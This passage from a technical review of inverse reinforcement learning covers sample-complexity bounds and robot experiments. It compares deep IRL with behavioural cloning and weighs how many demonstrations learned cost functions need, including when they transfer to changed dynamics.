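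Random dynamics can make the problem harder. If the arm's motors sometimes slip, the time it spends near the vase depends on luck as well as on the expert's choices, which adds noise to the average features but no information about the weights. A learner can avoid most of this noise by maximising the likelihood of each action given the state in which the expert took it. But that loss is not convex in the reward, so an optimiser may get stuck before reaching the minimum. It is still not known whether any method for random dynamics is both statistically optimal and computationally practical, even for small finite problems.

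### Sample bounds for continuous spaces

Kamoutsi and colleagues calculated how many demonstrations are enough to find a cost under which the expert is nearly optimal. They write the cost as a weighted sum of k basis functions, which play the part of features. The number of demonstrations is

m ≥ 8K²θ² k ln(8k/δ) / ((1−γ)²ε²)

where K is the largest value of any basis function, θ limits the total size of the weights, δ is the permitted probability of failure and ε is the permitted error. With three basis functions, K = θ = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1.5 million demonstrations of 30 steps each. The similar formula of Abbeel and Ng gives about 290,000 for the same values, although their driving experiment needed only one demonstration per style. Both formulas give a number that is sufficient in the worst case, and a smaller number may well do.

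The factor k in front of the logarithm also appears to be avoidable. Kamoutsi and colleagues limit the sum of the absolute weights to θ, so the error in the total cost is at most θ times the largest error for any single basis function. Their averaging argument then works without k, giving about 490,000 demonstrations for three basis functions and 860,000 for 300. With this kind of restriction, the number of demonstrations depends much more on the total size of the weights than on how many there are.

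More demonstrations cannot correct a poor choice of basis functions. The bound has a separate error term for how badly those functions approximate the true cost and the value function, and this term does not depend on m. To represent any smooth cost over 27 inputs at a resolution of one tenth, we would need about one local basis function for each of the 10²⁷ cells. The number of cells would then enter the bound through k, and also through θ, because the weights of that many functions can have an enormous sum.

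Kamoutsi and colleagues report that the number of random state-action pairs their algorithm must sample grows exponentially with dimension. At each pair, the algorithm checks that no action beats the value function it has found. For the arm's 21 state and action dimensions, reducing ε tenfold multiplies the required number of pairs by about 10²¹. These checks require computer time and calls to a simulator, not demonstrations. In a test on a one-dimensional system with nine basis functions for the cost, the algorithm needed far fewer samples than the theory suggested.

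Dexter and colleagues assume that the learner already knows the expert's policy exactly, and ask how many observed transitions, rather than demonstrations, it needs to learn the dynamics. In their main setting, the state is a single number and there are finitely many actions. If k basis functions describe the dynamics accurately enough, the number of transitions grows as k² log(k/δ). With k = 5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, their bound for estimating the dynamics comes to about 138,000 transitions per action.

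The guarantee of a correct reward requires the matrix that represents the dynamics to have a norm below 1/(2γ). Because transition probabilities add to one, this norm is at least 1, so the guarantee applies only when γ is below one half. At such discount factors, a reward ten steps ahead has less than a thousandth of its full weight. The experiment that tested the reward algorithm used γ = 0.7, which is outside this range.

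For states with many dimensions, Dexter and colleagues propose splitting the state into groups of variables that evolve independently. The learner can then solve a small problem for each group and add up the rewards. If the arm's fourteen state variables formed seven independent pairs, the number of cells would fall from 10¹⁴ to 7 × 100 = 700. However, a real arm's joints aren't independent, because swinging the shoulder also moves the elbow. Even on a robot whose joints moved independently, the split would fail if the expert slowed one joint because another was moving fast, since the expert's actions would then link the two groups.

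### When IRL and cloning are the same problem

Unlike behavioural cloning, IRL can use the dynamics, so it might need fewer demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that whether it does depends on which rewards the learner considers.

The theorem concerns entropy-regularised IRL, which looks for the reward that minimises

(highest total reward any policy can achieve, including entropy bonuses) − (average total reward of the demonstrations)

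Take any policy p that a cloning method could return, and consider its myopic reward, r(x, a) = λ log p(a|x). At the last step of the task, the value of a state is

V(x) = λ log Σₐ exp(r(x, a)/λ) = λ log Σₐ p(a|x) = λ log 1 = 0

Since there is no future value to add, the same calculation gives zero at the step before, and at every earlier step. The best policy for this reward is p itself, and the highest achievable total is zero. The IRL loss is therefore the negative of the average of Σ λ log p(a|x) over the demonstrations, which is λ times the ordinary cloning loss and does not depend on the dynamics.

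For example, suppose a policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and λ = 1. The corresponding rewards are −0.22 and −1.61. If the expert takes the first action in eight of ten one-step demonstrations, the average reward is −0.50, and the IRL loss and the cloning loss are both 0.50.

So if the reward class consists only of these scaled log-policies, IRL and cloning have the same solutions for any set of demonstrations, even when the dynamics are random. This result requires only that the log-probabilities are bounded.

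With unlimited data, IRL over a class of rewards is the same problem as behavioral cloning restricted to policies that are optimal for some reward in the class. With a finite number of demonstrations, the two problems are still the same if the dynamics are deterministic. If the dynamics are random, their losses differ by a term that depends on whether the expert happened to reach better or worse states than expected.

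The statistical advantage of this kind of IRL therefore comes from restricting the reward. The dynamics help by turning a simple restriction on rewards into a useful restriction on policies. In the cup and vase example, three weights might determine the right movement for every position of the vase, while a policy that lists those movements directly would be complicated. IRL should need fewer demonstrations than cloning in that case. Cloning has the advantage when the expert follows a simple rule that no reward in the chosen class would produce.

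Deep IRL and deep cloning may still need different numbers of demonstrations, because a reward network and a policy network of the same size represent different sets of behaviour, and training may favour different solutions within each set. But if the reward network can represent every log-policy that the cloning network can, using IRL alone does not rule out any of those policies. IRL can then need fewer demonstrations only if the network or its training favours some rewards over others.

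### What cloning needs

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that behavior cloning can need fewer demonstrations than the usual argument implies. That argument starts from the error rate at each step. A task with H steps gives the learner H chances to make a mistake, and each mistake could lose all of the achievable reward R. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = H, and the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed accuracy grows as H².

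They prove that, for a deterministic expert, cloning with the logarithmic loss falls short of the expert's total reward by at most about R log|Π| / n, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. This bound doesn't have the extra factor of H, and the reason is easiest to see when all the candidates are deterministic. If a candidate would disagree with the expert at some step in a fraction p of trajectories, its chance of matching all n demonstrations is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 candidates and 100 demonstrations, we can be 95% confident that every candidate that matches them all disagrees with the expert in less than 10% of trajectories, however long the trajectories are.

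The result requires that the candidates include the expert's policy and that the policy share parameters across steps, since learning a separate rule for each step reintroduces the factor of H. Foster and colleagues checked the prediction on a simulated walking robot, with rewards scaled so that the total did not depend on the length of the task. The clone's shortfall was about the same for short and long walks. They also prove that asking the expert for corrections, the standard remedy for covariate shift, cannot improve the worst case without further assumptions.

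An expert who acts randomly, as the maximum entropy model assumes, is harder to match. The bound on lost reward then has a term that generally falls only as 1/√n, even though the distance between the learner's and expert's trajectory distributions still falls at the faster rate.

Continuous actions create a more serious difficulty. A learner almost never reproduces a deterministic expert's torque exactly, so it fails a test of exact agreement in every trajectory, however small its errors. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2025 result by Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, who showed that when actions are continuous, the errors of cloning methods that return smooth policies grow exponentially with the length of the task in the worst case.

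IRL can avoid that growth because it uses the dynamics to predict where its errors lead. For each reward function in the class, the average reward over the demonstrations has some sampling error. Apart from a term for the entropy bonus, the reward IRL loses is at most twice the largest of these errors. This guarantee applies only if the true reward is in the class.

This guarantee is only useful if the class of rewards is small enough. For three bounded features, the largest sampling error falls as 1/√n. For all bounded rewards on a continuous space, it may never fall, because some reward is always high only at the recorded points. For all rewards with a limited slope over d inputs, it falls only as about n^(−1/d) in the worst case. With 27 inputs, halving the guaranteed limit on the loss would take 2²⁷, or about 134 million, times as many demonstrations. The actual loss could be much smaller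 than this limit, but the problem shown by the cell count remains even when the dynamics are known.

### What is proved for neural costs

The equivalence between IRL and cloning holds for any class of bounded rewards, including neural ones. The 1/n theorem for the weights applies to a neural reward only if every layer except the last is fixed in advance, so that the outputs of the fixed layers serve as features. With 100 outputs, the formula d/(2n) gives 5,000 demonstrations for a divergence of 0.01, not counting any data used to train the fixed layers. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* leaves the extension to more general reward classes as an open problem.

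One difficulty is that the error in the weights means little for a full network, because two networks can have completely different weights and compute the same cost. A theorem would therefore have to compare the cost functions themselves and allow for shaping.

A weaker guarantee does cover networks. It applies to IRL by maximum likelihood, and bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's and learner's trajectory distributions, a measure that runs from 0 to 2. When the class of rewards includes one that reproduces the expert, the bound is roughly

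4 log(2N/δ)/n + 4ε

where N is the number of representative distributions needed to approximate every distribution in the class to within ε. This result needs neither linear rewards nor a minimum number of demonstrations.

If a network's predictions change by a limited amount with each parameter, log N is at most the number of parameters times a logarithmic factor. The smallest cost network in guided cost learning had about 3,000 parameters. Even if the logarithmic factor were 1, the bound would require about 120,000 demonstrations to bring its main term down to 0.1, compared with 120 for a cost function with three weights.

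These numbers probably overstate how many demonstrations a real network needs, because the calculation covers every setting of the parameters, whereas training may reach only a small and fairly simple part of the class. In the corrected version of Kamoutsi and colleagues' bound, a limit on the size of the weights can matter more than their number. Foster and colleagues' analysis applies to deep policy networks, but only if we can control the complexity of the class and the class contains the expert. None of these results measures how much a cost network's inductive biases reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

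The guarantee for networks also assumes that training comes close to the lowest possible loss. With deterministic dynamics, the loss is convex in the reward, but generally not in the weights of a network that computes the reward. A practical algorithm might therefore learn a poor reward even with enough demonstrations.

Even when training succeeds, the guarantee covers only imitation under the training dynamics. It does not apply to a policy re-optimised on the learned cost after the dynamics change.

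## How many demonstrations the experiments needed

The theoretical bounds for neural costs require far more demonstrations than anyone would record on a robot arm, so experiments are a better guide to how many a particular task needs. But most experiments use one fixed number of demonstrations and report how well the method did. If a method succeeds with 20 demonstrations, then 20 were enough for that task, but five might have been enough too. To find out how many a method needs, researchers have to repeat the test with different numbers of demonstrations.

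### Two grid worlds with opposite results

The early tests of deep IRL varied the number of demonstrations. In 2015, Wulfmeier and colleagues compared their neural-network reward with the Gaussian process of Levine and colleagues on two kinds of grid. The demonstrations came from a program that followed the best policy but chose 30% of its actions at random. The researchers scored each learned reward by finding the best policy for it and measuring how much less true reward that policy earned than the best possible policy.

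In Objectworld, the Gaussian process learned a good reward from a few demonstrations, and the network needed more to reach the same level. Objectworld is a grid of 32 by 32 cells with coloured objects scattered over it. The inputs for each cell are the distances to the nearest object of each colour. The reward is positive if a cell is within three cells of the first colour and within two cells of the second, negative if it is within three cells of the first but not within two of the second, and zero elsewhere.

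In Binaryworld, every cell is randomly red or blue, and the inputs for each cell are the colours of the nine cells in the 3-by-3 block centred on it. The reward is positive if exactly four are blue, negative if exactly five are blue, and zero otherwise. Here the Gaussian process needed more demonstrations.

The reversal comes from the kernel, which builds in the assumption that similar inputs have similar rewards. This assumption works well in Objectworld, where moving one cell changes each distance by at most one and usually leaves the reward unchanged. It fails badly in Binaryworld. For example, a block with four blue cells has a positive reward, but of the nine blocks made by changing the colour of one cell, five have a negative reward and four have none. The kernel therefore spreads evidence about a block to similar blocks where it is misleading, and the Gaussian process has to learn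 the 512 possible blocks more or less one by one.

A network can avoid this by adding up its inputs. Let n be the number of blue cells, and let [z] mean z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The whole reward is then

[n − 3] − 3[n − 4] + 3[n − 5] − [n − 6]

which is 1 at n = 4, −1 at n = 5 and 0 at every other count. Four hidden units are enough to compute it. Once a network has found the count, a demonstration that passes through one block with four blue cells is evidence about all 126 such blocks. Wulfmeier and colleagues' network reconstructed the reward accurately from 128 demonstrations, while the Gaussian process gave inaccurate values for blocks that it had not encountered.

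In a further test, the network received only the raw map, showing which object stood in each cell, and had to learn the spatial features. It needed more demonstrations than the network given ready-made features, but with enough of them it performed almost as well. The increase is roughly the number of demonstrations needed to learn the features, although this network was also deeper, which may account for some of the difference.

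Both worlds are small and finite, and the learner was given the dynamics, so the numbers do not carry over to a robot. The reason for the reversal probably applies to robots too. A neural cost can need more or fewer demonstrations than a rival method, depending on which method's built-in assumptions better fit the expert's cost.

### Guided cost learning on simulated and real arms

Tests on continuous robot tasks followed in 2016, when Finn and colleagues tried guided cost learning on three simulated tasks: steering a point around obstacles, reaching past obstacles with a three-joint arm, and inserting a peg into a hole with a seven-joint arm. The demonstrations came from controllers they had trained on a known cost. They report 20 to 32 demonstrations in the main text, but list 40 for the point and 20 for each arm in the appendix.

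Each demonstration lasted 100 steps, so the peg task provided about 2,000 recorded states to train a cost network with about 16,000 parameters. In four test conditions, guided cost learning generally did better than two earlier sampling methods, which rarely improved with more samples. A neural cost can evidently work with fewer data points than parameters, probably because its quadratic starting point and the smoothness penalties kept it simple.

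Finn and colleagues then moved to a PR2, a two-armed research robot, and guided one of its arms by hand to record human demonstrations. The main text gives 25 to 30 demonstrations per task, but the appendix lists 20 for placing a dish in a rack, at nine positions along the rack, and 30 for pouring almonds into a cup. Their hand-written cost function for the dish task produced fast, aggressive movements that cracked a plate.

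| Task and cost | Earlier sampling method | Guided cost learning, policy trained along with the cost | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural cost | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural cost | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, cost without hidden layers | 0% | 0% | Not tested |

The dish figures are the share of trials in which the plate ended up unbroken in the correct slot. The pouring figures are the share of 15 almonds that ended up in the target cup, averaged over two cup positions, so 84.7% is about 13 almonds and 34% is about five. Learning the neural network cost functions also took 90 trial runs for the dish, and 75 and 130 for the two cup positions.

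### Why the pouring cost worked less well when reused

Both pouring results came from the same 30 demonstrations. For the higher one, the robot practised with the cup in its new position while the cost function was still changing, so new samples could reveal movements to which the network gave too low a cost. For the lower one, Finn and colleagues fixed the cost function and trained a new controller on it. Nothing then corrected the network's errors, so the new controller could exploit them.

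Thirty demonstrations were enough for the robot to pour well if it could keep revising the cost function as it practised, but not enough to learn a cost function that worked reliably without revision. Finn and colleagues suggest that practising on a new version of the task helps by giving the algorithm information about how the task varies, which the demonstrations only partly cover.

More demonstrations of the same kind might not have helped much. The 30 cup positions lay within a rectangle of 28 by 13 centimetres, about one every 3.5 centimetres, so they already covered variation in cup position well. But people showing a robot how to pour mostly pour correctly, so their demonstrations contain little information about the many ways to spill. The optimiser may also explain part of the gap, since a controller that improves in small steps from a poor start can fail even with a good cost function.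 Finn and colleagues did not repeat the test with more demonstrations, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

The dish cost, by contrast, worked just as well when reused for other target positions. Its inputs described the gripper relative to the slot, so a correct placement gave the same inputs wherever the slot was. The designers had in effect chosen inputs that let the cost transfer, which they had not done for pouring.

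### Matching simulated experts from a few trajectories

People who doubt that IRL needs many demonstrations often point to Ho and Ermon's 2016 experiments with GAIL, which covered nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid walk. Ho and Ermon trained the expert policies by reinforcement learning on the true cost, and recorded trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each. They used between 4 and 25 trajectories for most of the walking and running robots, and between 80 and 240 for the humanoid.

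GAIL almost always scored at least 0.7 on the more complex robots, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. On the humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size. Behavioural cloning did well on four of the smaller robots once it had enough data, but never passed 0.6 on the humanoid. Cloning was at some disadvantage because it had to set aside 30% of its data to decide when to stop training, which left about 140 pairs to learn from when it had four trajectories. Even so, it needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on Reacher, in which a two-joint arm moves its tip to a target.

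"A handful of trajectories" is therefore a fair description for the smaller robots but not for the humanoid. GAIL also needed a lot of practice. Ho and Ermon report that it took about as many trial steps as reinforcement learning had needed to train the experts from the true cost function. HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, needed about 25 million steps, or 125,000 for every recorded pair in the smallest dataset. Practice lets the learner find out where its own errors lead, which cloning cannot do.

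These results concern imitation only, because GAIL leaves no usable cost function at the end of training. They also depend on experts that are unusually easy to learn from. The experts are trained policies, which behave consistently, have the same body as the learner and react only to what the learner can also observe. A person guiding a robot by hand may hesitate, change strategy between attempts or respond to something the robot's sensors miss.

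Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) examined this difference in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, a study of more than 500,000 agents trained with different combinations of over 50 design choices. They concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, and that methods tuned only on artificial data may perform badly on human data. Knowing that four trajectories from a trained policy were enough is therefore little help in estimating how many a person would have to record.

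### Learning from a single trajectory

Recursive deep IRL, which Ghanem and colleagues published in 2025, went down to one expert trajectory per task. They designed it for situations in which an observer has to work out an opponent's aims as events unfold, so it updates the cost after every recorded state instead of waiting for a full batch. Each update compares the expert's latest state with one that the learner's current controller produced:

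θ_new = θ − P × (gradient of the expert's cost − gradient of the learner's cost)

Here θ stands for the weights of the cost network, and P is a matrix that sets the size and direction of the step. Ordinary gradient descent would use a fixed number in its place. The algorithm recalculates P every time from the curvature of the cost:

P_new = [ (P + Q)⁻¹ + (curvature of the expert's cost − curvature of the learner's cost) ]⁻¹

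The small constant matrix Q keeps the steps from shrinking to zero. For a single weight, Ghanem and colleagues' starting values are 0.01 for P and 0.0001 for Q. A curvature difference of 100 then reduces P to 0.005, which halves the step.

The scheme resembles the extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements. But it uses a difference between two curvatures, which can be negative, unlike the curvature term in a Kalman filter. The update rule does not prevent this difference from making P negative, which would send the step in the wrong direction. In the example, a difference of −90 would raise P to 0.11, and a difference of −100 would make it negative.

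Ghanem and colleagues recorded only the expert's states, for 150 to 200 steps, and reused that trajectory in every training episode. They gave all the competing methods the same planner for choosing actions. The scores below are averages over all training episodes and 12 runs, on a scale where the expert scores 1.

| Task | Recursive deep IRL | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.99 | 0.95 |
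| Driving an underpowered car up a hill | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.50 | −0.23 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Averaging over the whole of training favours a method that learns quickly, even if a slower one ends up equally good. The HalfCheetah result also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.59. The cost networks had only two layers of 16 units, or roughly 500 weights for Hopper. Larger networks would be computationally demanding, because the size of P grows with the square of the number of weights.

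A single demonstration was enough partly because the planner simulated so many steps. On HalfCheetah, it simulated 500 possible futures of 50 steps each before every action, or 5 million steps over a 200-step episode. An accurate simulator this fast supplies a great deal of information about the dynamics, so the cost network does not have to learn them from the expert. However, the simulator contains no information about the expert's goal. Ghanem and colleagues also evaluated the learned costs only in the conditions where they had learned them.

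They also tested the method on a simulated radar chasing a moving target. The observer had to infer the radar's reward, which depended on how precisely the radar could locate the target. Recursive deep IRL reached an average total of 925 under the true reward, compared with 423 for guided cost learning. The network received only the three coordinates of the displacement between radar and target, so it had to learn over a much smaller space than one of raw joint angles and velocities.

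### When practice is limited

Few learners can practise for millions of steps outside a simulator. In *Videos are Sample-Efficient Supervisions*, Liu, Li and Zhao (2025) allowed only 100,000 steps of practice on each of eight simulated continuous tasks. The learner saw video of an expert but had no record of the expert's actions. Their method, a form of behavioural cloning, first learns to represent what changes between consecutive frames, then uses the learner's own practice to work out which actions cause those changes, and finally clones the actions it has inferred.

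The method reached an average of 78% of the expert's score from 100,000 video transitions per task, while an adversarial method that infers a reward from the video reached 20%. At the benchmark's standard episode length, 100,000 transitions make up 100 to 200 episodes, so both methods used more than a handful of demonstrations.

The limit on practice explains much of this result, so the comparison doesn't by itself show that reward inference needs more demonstrations than cloning. Two ordinary reinforcement learning methods that received the true reward reached only 34% and 45% in the same number of steps, and a learner that first had to infer the reward was unlikely to do better. Liu and colleagues note that the adversarial method works well for continuous control when it has enough practice.

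They also varied the amount of video on two of the tasks. With 50,000 transitions, their method came close to the expert on both. With 20,000, it still matched the expert at spinning an object with a robot finger and learned a useful policy for reaching, but with 5,000 it performed worse. "Sample-efficient" in the title refers to the amount of practice, and they still used many more expert recordings than Ho and Ermon did. The two numbers are not directly comparable, though, because learning from images without any actions is harder.

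### 25,000 stretches of driving

The largest dataset in the early years of this literature came from a modified golf cart. Over a year, 13 people drove it more than 120 kilometres along footpaths and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes, England. In *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) cut the recordings into over 25,000 demonstrations of about 15 metres each. They deliberately made many of them overlap, because the same ground looks different to a laser scanner from different distances. Without the overlaps, 120 kilometres would yield about 8,000 demonstrations.

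The network took a map of 100 by 100 cells around the cart and produced a cost for every cell. The map gave each cell's average height, variation in height and visibility. Because the map is a grid, the learner could use exact dynamic programming, which is impractical for a robot arm.

To compare the learned costs with their vehicles' existing hand-made cost, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner added artificial paths that ran into obstacles. They set each cost's threshold so that it rejected all of these paths, then measured what share of human-driven paths it also rejected. The hand-made cost wrongly rejected 44% and the best network 21%. Two other networks trained on the same data rejected 47% and 100%. With this many demonstrations, whether a learned cost beat the hand-made one still depended on the network's design.

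The researchers then tilted one scanner's calibration by one degree. The hand-made cost function treated the resulting distortions as obstacles and rejected 97% of the drivable paths. A network trained on the distorted data rejected 53%, because its training data included people driving over ground that looked similar.

The published comparisons all use the full dataset, so they don't show whether 25,000 demonstrations were necessary. The test may also overstate how well the networks perform, because Wulfmeier and colleagues chose the 5% of demonstrations for testing at random, and a test path could overlap with one from training. Even the best cost was blurred around obstacles, because people mostly drive down the middle of a path. More driving of the same kind would add little information about the edges. The researchers propose adding examples of collisions, or asking an expert for advice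 in situations the learned policy gets into.

### Reusing a reward on a changed robot

Few experiments have tested whether a learned reward still works after the dynamics change. In the best-known tests, Fu and colleagues used AIRL to learn a reward from demonstrations by a simulated four-legged robot. They then shortened and disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on the fixed reward. The new policy had to find a different gait to move forward.

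The new policy scored about 130 when trained on a learned reward that depended only on the state, compared with about 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, the score fell to about −41. A GAIL policy moved to the damaged robot without retraining scored about −59. In a simpler test, in which the barrier in a small maze was moved, the state-only reward did almost as well as the true one, and the reward that could depend on actions again did badly.

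Restricting the reward, rather than adding demonstrations, improved transfer here. The score on the damaged robot was still well under half of what the true reward made possible, and the reward term was linear, not a deep network.

### Receding-horizon IRL and noisy motors

Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested neural costs on six continuous tasks and re-optimised them under a milder change, random noise in the motors. Their method tackles the difficulty of sampling whole trajectories by comparing only short segments. At each time step it does the following:

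1. Sample many action sequences, each K steps long, around the current plan, and run them in a simulator from the current state.
2. Give each sequence a weight that falls exponentially with its cost, corrected for how likely the sampler was to produce it.
3. Update the network to lower the cost of the expert's segments from the same time step and raise the cost of the weighted samples.
4. Average the sampled sequences by weight to get a new plan, carry out its first action, and start again from the next state.

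The gradient has the same form as in guided cost learning, but the samples are much easier to draw. Hopper has three motors and the task lasts 1,000 steps, so a whole trajectory contains 3,000 action values, while a segment with K = 20 contains only 60. However, the planner cannot look further ahead than K steps. On Hopper, K = 5 learned quickly but stalled at a score of about 1,100, while K = 20 reached 3,072, close to the expert's 3,222. K = 100 did hardly any better and needed more than ten times as many steps.

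The cost is a neural function of the state plus a fixed quadratic penalty on the actions, so the demonstrations need to contain only states. The simulator must be able to restart from any state the learner reaches. Xu and colleagues also prove that the mismatch between the states the learner and the expert visit grows only linearly with the length of the task. But the proof assumes that from any state the learner reaches, some policy could return it to the expert's distribution of states in a single step, which is impossible for a robot that has started to fall over.

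For the transfer test, they learned each cost from an expert without noise, held it fixed, and re-optimised a policy with noise in the motors. The table gives the results at the higher of two noise levels, as fractions of the expert's score without noise. It also includes the expert's score under the same noise, because noise makes the tasks harder for the expert too.

| Task | Expert | Receding-horizon IRL | f-IRL | AIRL | GAIL policy, not retrained |
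|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Hopper | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Walker, a two-legged robot | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

f-IRL is a method from 2020 that matches how often the expert visits each state. Xu and colleagues describe their own method's losses on Hopper and Walker as mild, and next to the expert's they look smaller still. On Walker, the re-optimised policy scored 0.69 where the expert itself managed only 0.72. On the lunar lander and Ant, it did better than the expert under the same noise. The GAIL policies for Hopper and Walker had scored 0.82 and 0.50 without noise, and almost all of that performance disappeared.

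The AIRL results are hard to interpret because AIRL scored 0.01 on Hopper and 0.00 on Walker even without noise. It had not learned those tasks, so it had nothing to transfer. Adding noise is also a milder change in dynamics than disabling two legs, because an action still has the same effect on average. Receding-horizon IRL chooses its actions by planning in a simulator, which may account for part of its advantage over methods that train a policy network. Xu and colleagues leave open whether their cost functions would work with a different optimiser.

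### Behaviour in training conditions and transfer

These experiments measured different things, so their demonstration counts are not directly comparable. The next table separates results obtained while the method was still learning from those obtained after researchers had fixed the reward or cost and used it in new conditions.

| Experiment | Demonstrations | While still learning | Fixed cost in new conditions |
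|---|---|---|---|
| Grid worlds, 2015 | Varied | Network needed more than a Gaussian process on one grid, fewer on the other | Same pattern on new maps |
| Guided cost learning, dish | 20 to 30, human | 100% success | 100% success |
| Guided cost learning, pouring | About 30, human | 84.7% of almonds | 34% of almonds |
| GAIL, complex robots | 4 to 25, or 80 to 240 for the humanoid | Mostly at least 70% of expert | No usable cost |
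| Golf cart | 25,000, human, overlapping | 21% of good paths rejected, against 44% for the hand-made cost | Not tested |
| AIRL, two legs disabled | One fixed set | Learned to imitate the intact robot | 130, against 316 with the true reward |
| Receding-horizon IRL, Walker | One fixed set | 99% of expert | 69%, where the expert managed 72% |
| Recursive deep IRL | 1 | 50% to 99% of expert | Not tested |
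| Cloning from video | 100,000 transitions | 78% of expert | No cost inferred |

Deep IRL often doesn't need many demonstrations when tested in the conditions it was trained in, at least if the expert is simulated and the learner gets plenty of practice. Fewer of the experiments used human demonstrations, but 20 to 30 were enough for two tasks on a real robot arm.

There is less evidence on transfer. Only the grid-world experiments both varied the number of demonstrations and tested the learned reward in new surroundings, and their dynamics stayed the same. None of the continuous experiments measured how a re-optimised policy improves as the number of demonstrations grows. They do show that methods given the same demonstrations can transfer very differently, as the two kinds of AIRL reward did on the damaged robot.

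## Experiments that add structure to the cost

In theory, IRL can learn from fewer demonstrations than cloning only if something restricts the rewards it considers, and a neural cost restricts them very little. If this lack of structure is why deep IRL needs so much data, adding structure should reduce the number of demonstrations it needs. Researchers have tried teaching robots features, limiting the form of the cost, starting from an existing cost, and choosing the conditions in which the expert works.

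### Teaching features one at a time

Andreea Bobu and colleagues ran the most direct test in 2022, in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*. A seven-joint arm had to carry a cup while staying close to a table and away from a laptop and a person. Demonstrations alone would have to convey both which features of the task matter and how much each one matters. In their method, a person first teaches the robot each feature separately, then gives one to three demonstrations, from which the robot learns only the features' weights.

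To teach a feature, the person records short movements called feature traces. For closeness to the laptop, the person holds the arm above the laptop and guides it away until the distance feels comfortable. The feature's value should fall all the way along, so in any pair of states from the trace, the earlier one should have the higher value. A trace of 31 states, the average length, therefore supplies 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 comparisons. A neural network φ learns the feature by making these comparisons as probable as possible under the model

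P(s has a higher value than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Another term in the loss pushes the starts of all traces towards one shared value and the ends towards another. Without it, the values would be in the right order within each trace but could not be compared between traces. The reward is then a weighted sum of the learned features, and maximum entropy IRL finds the weights.

Each feature network took 27 inputs, three coordinates for each of seven joints and two objects, and had about 6,000 parameters. The method still uses large networks, but it trains them on more informative data. Demonstrations pass mostly through good states and show only that the whole trajectory was good. A trace includes bad states, such as a cup held right over a laptop, and provides a ranking of every state along it.

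### Taught features against deep IRL

The deep IRL baseline was a single network that computed the reward directly from the 27 inputs. The next table shows the largest amount of data each method received. The numbers of recorded states are estimates based on average lengths of 64 states per demonstration and 31 per trace.

| What the true reward depends on | Taught features | Deep IRL | Recorded states, taught features | Recorded states, deep IRL |
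|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 10 traces, 1 demonstration | 10 demonstrations | 370 | 640 |
| Table and laptop | 20 traces, 2 demonstrations | 20 demonstrations | 750 | 1,280 |
| Table, laptop and person | 30 traces, 3 demonstrations | 30 demonstrations | 1,120 | 1,920 |

Teaching features cut the number of demonstrations tenfold, but the feature traces also take human effort. In the largest task, a person had to guide the arm 33 times to teach the features and weights, compared with 30 times for deep IRL. Those 33 recordings were shorter, so they contained about 40% fewer states in total.

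Bobu and colleagues compared the results in three ways. They measured the error in the learned reward at 10,000 states spread across the arm's reach, after rescaling the learned and true rewards to between 0 and 1. They used the learned reward to plan movements between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions, then scored those movements with the true reward. They also calculated how probable the best trajectories were under the learned reward.

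When the reward depended only on the table, deep IRL eventually learned it well, and its planned movements were just as good. With two or three features, it did worse on all three measures. It learned roughly where the laptop and the person were, but it did not balance the features correctly.

The evidence is strongest when measured by error in the reward, but this measure is somewhat unfair to deep IRL. A neural reward can contain a shaping term, which counts as error even though it does not change the best behaviour, while a weighted sum of taught features can hardly represent one. The scores for planned movements avoid this problem, but their difference across all three tasks was not statistically significant until the researchers repeated the test without the one-feature task.

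The baseline never received more than 30 demonstrations. In a related experiment with up to ten, its error did not fall consistently with more demonstrations, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that much more data might solve the problem. Taught features worked better for complex rewards when data was scarce, but the experiments do not show how many demonstrations deep IRL would have needed to perform as well.

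### When the features are wrong

Experts who knew how the algorithm worked taught all these features. Bobu and colleagues also asked 12 volunteers with technical backgrounds to teach the same three features. Because of the pandemic, the volunteers dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were much closer in quality to the experts' than to those of an untrained network.

When the robot already knew all but one feature, using a volunteer's version of the missing one still led to a more accurate reward than deep IRL. When all the features came from volunteers, the reward was not reliably more accurate. This comparison favoured deep IRL because it learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. Even so, the result suggests that errors in several features can add up and cancel the benefit. Demonstrations can change the weight on a bad feature but cannot correct the feature.

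A missing feature is sometimes easier to detect. When a person pushes the arm to correct it, the robot can calculate the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features it already has. If the real push was much larger than that, the person was probably trying to change something else, and the robot asks for traces of a new feature.

The feature networks also had trouble with irrelevant inputs. When the researchers added nine numbers for the hand's orientation, some features became much less accurate because the networks relied on coincidences in the traces. In the main experiments, each network therefore received either positions or orientations. For a feature about passing between two objects, reducing the 27 inputs to the nine relevant ones let the network learn details it had missed, even though nobody specified how to combine those nine.

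### Asking a language model what matters

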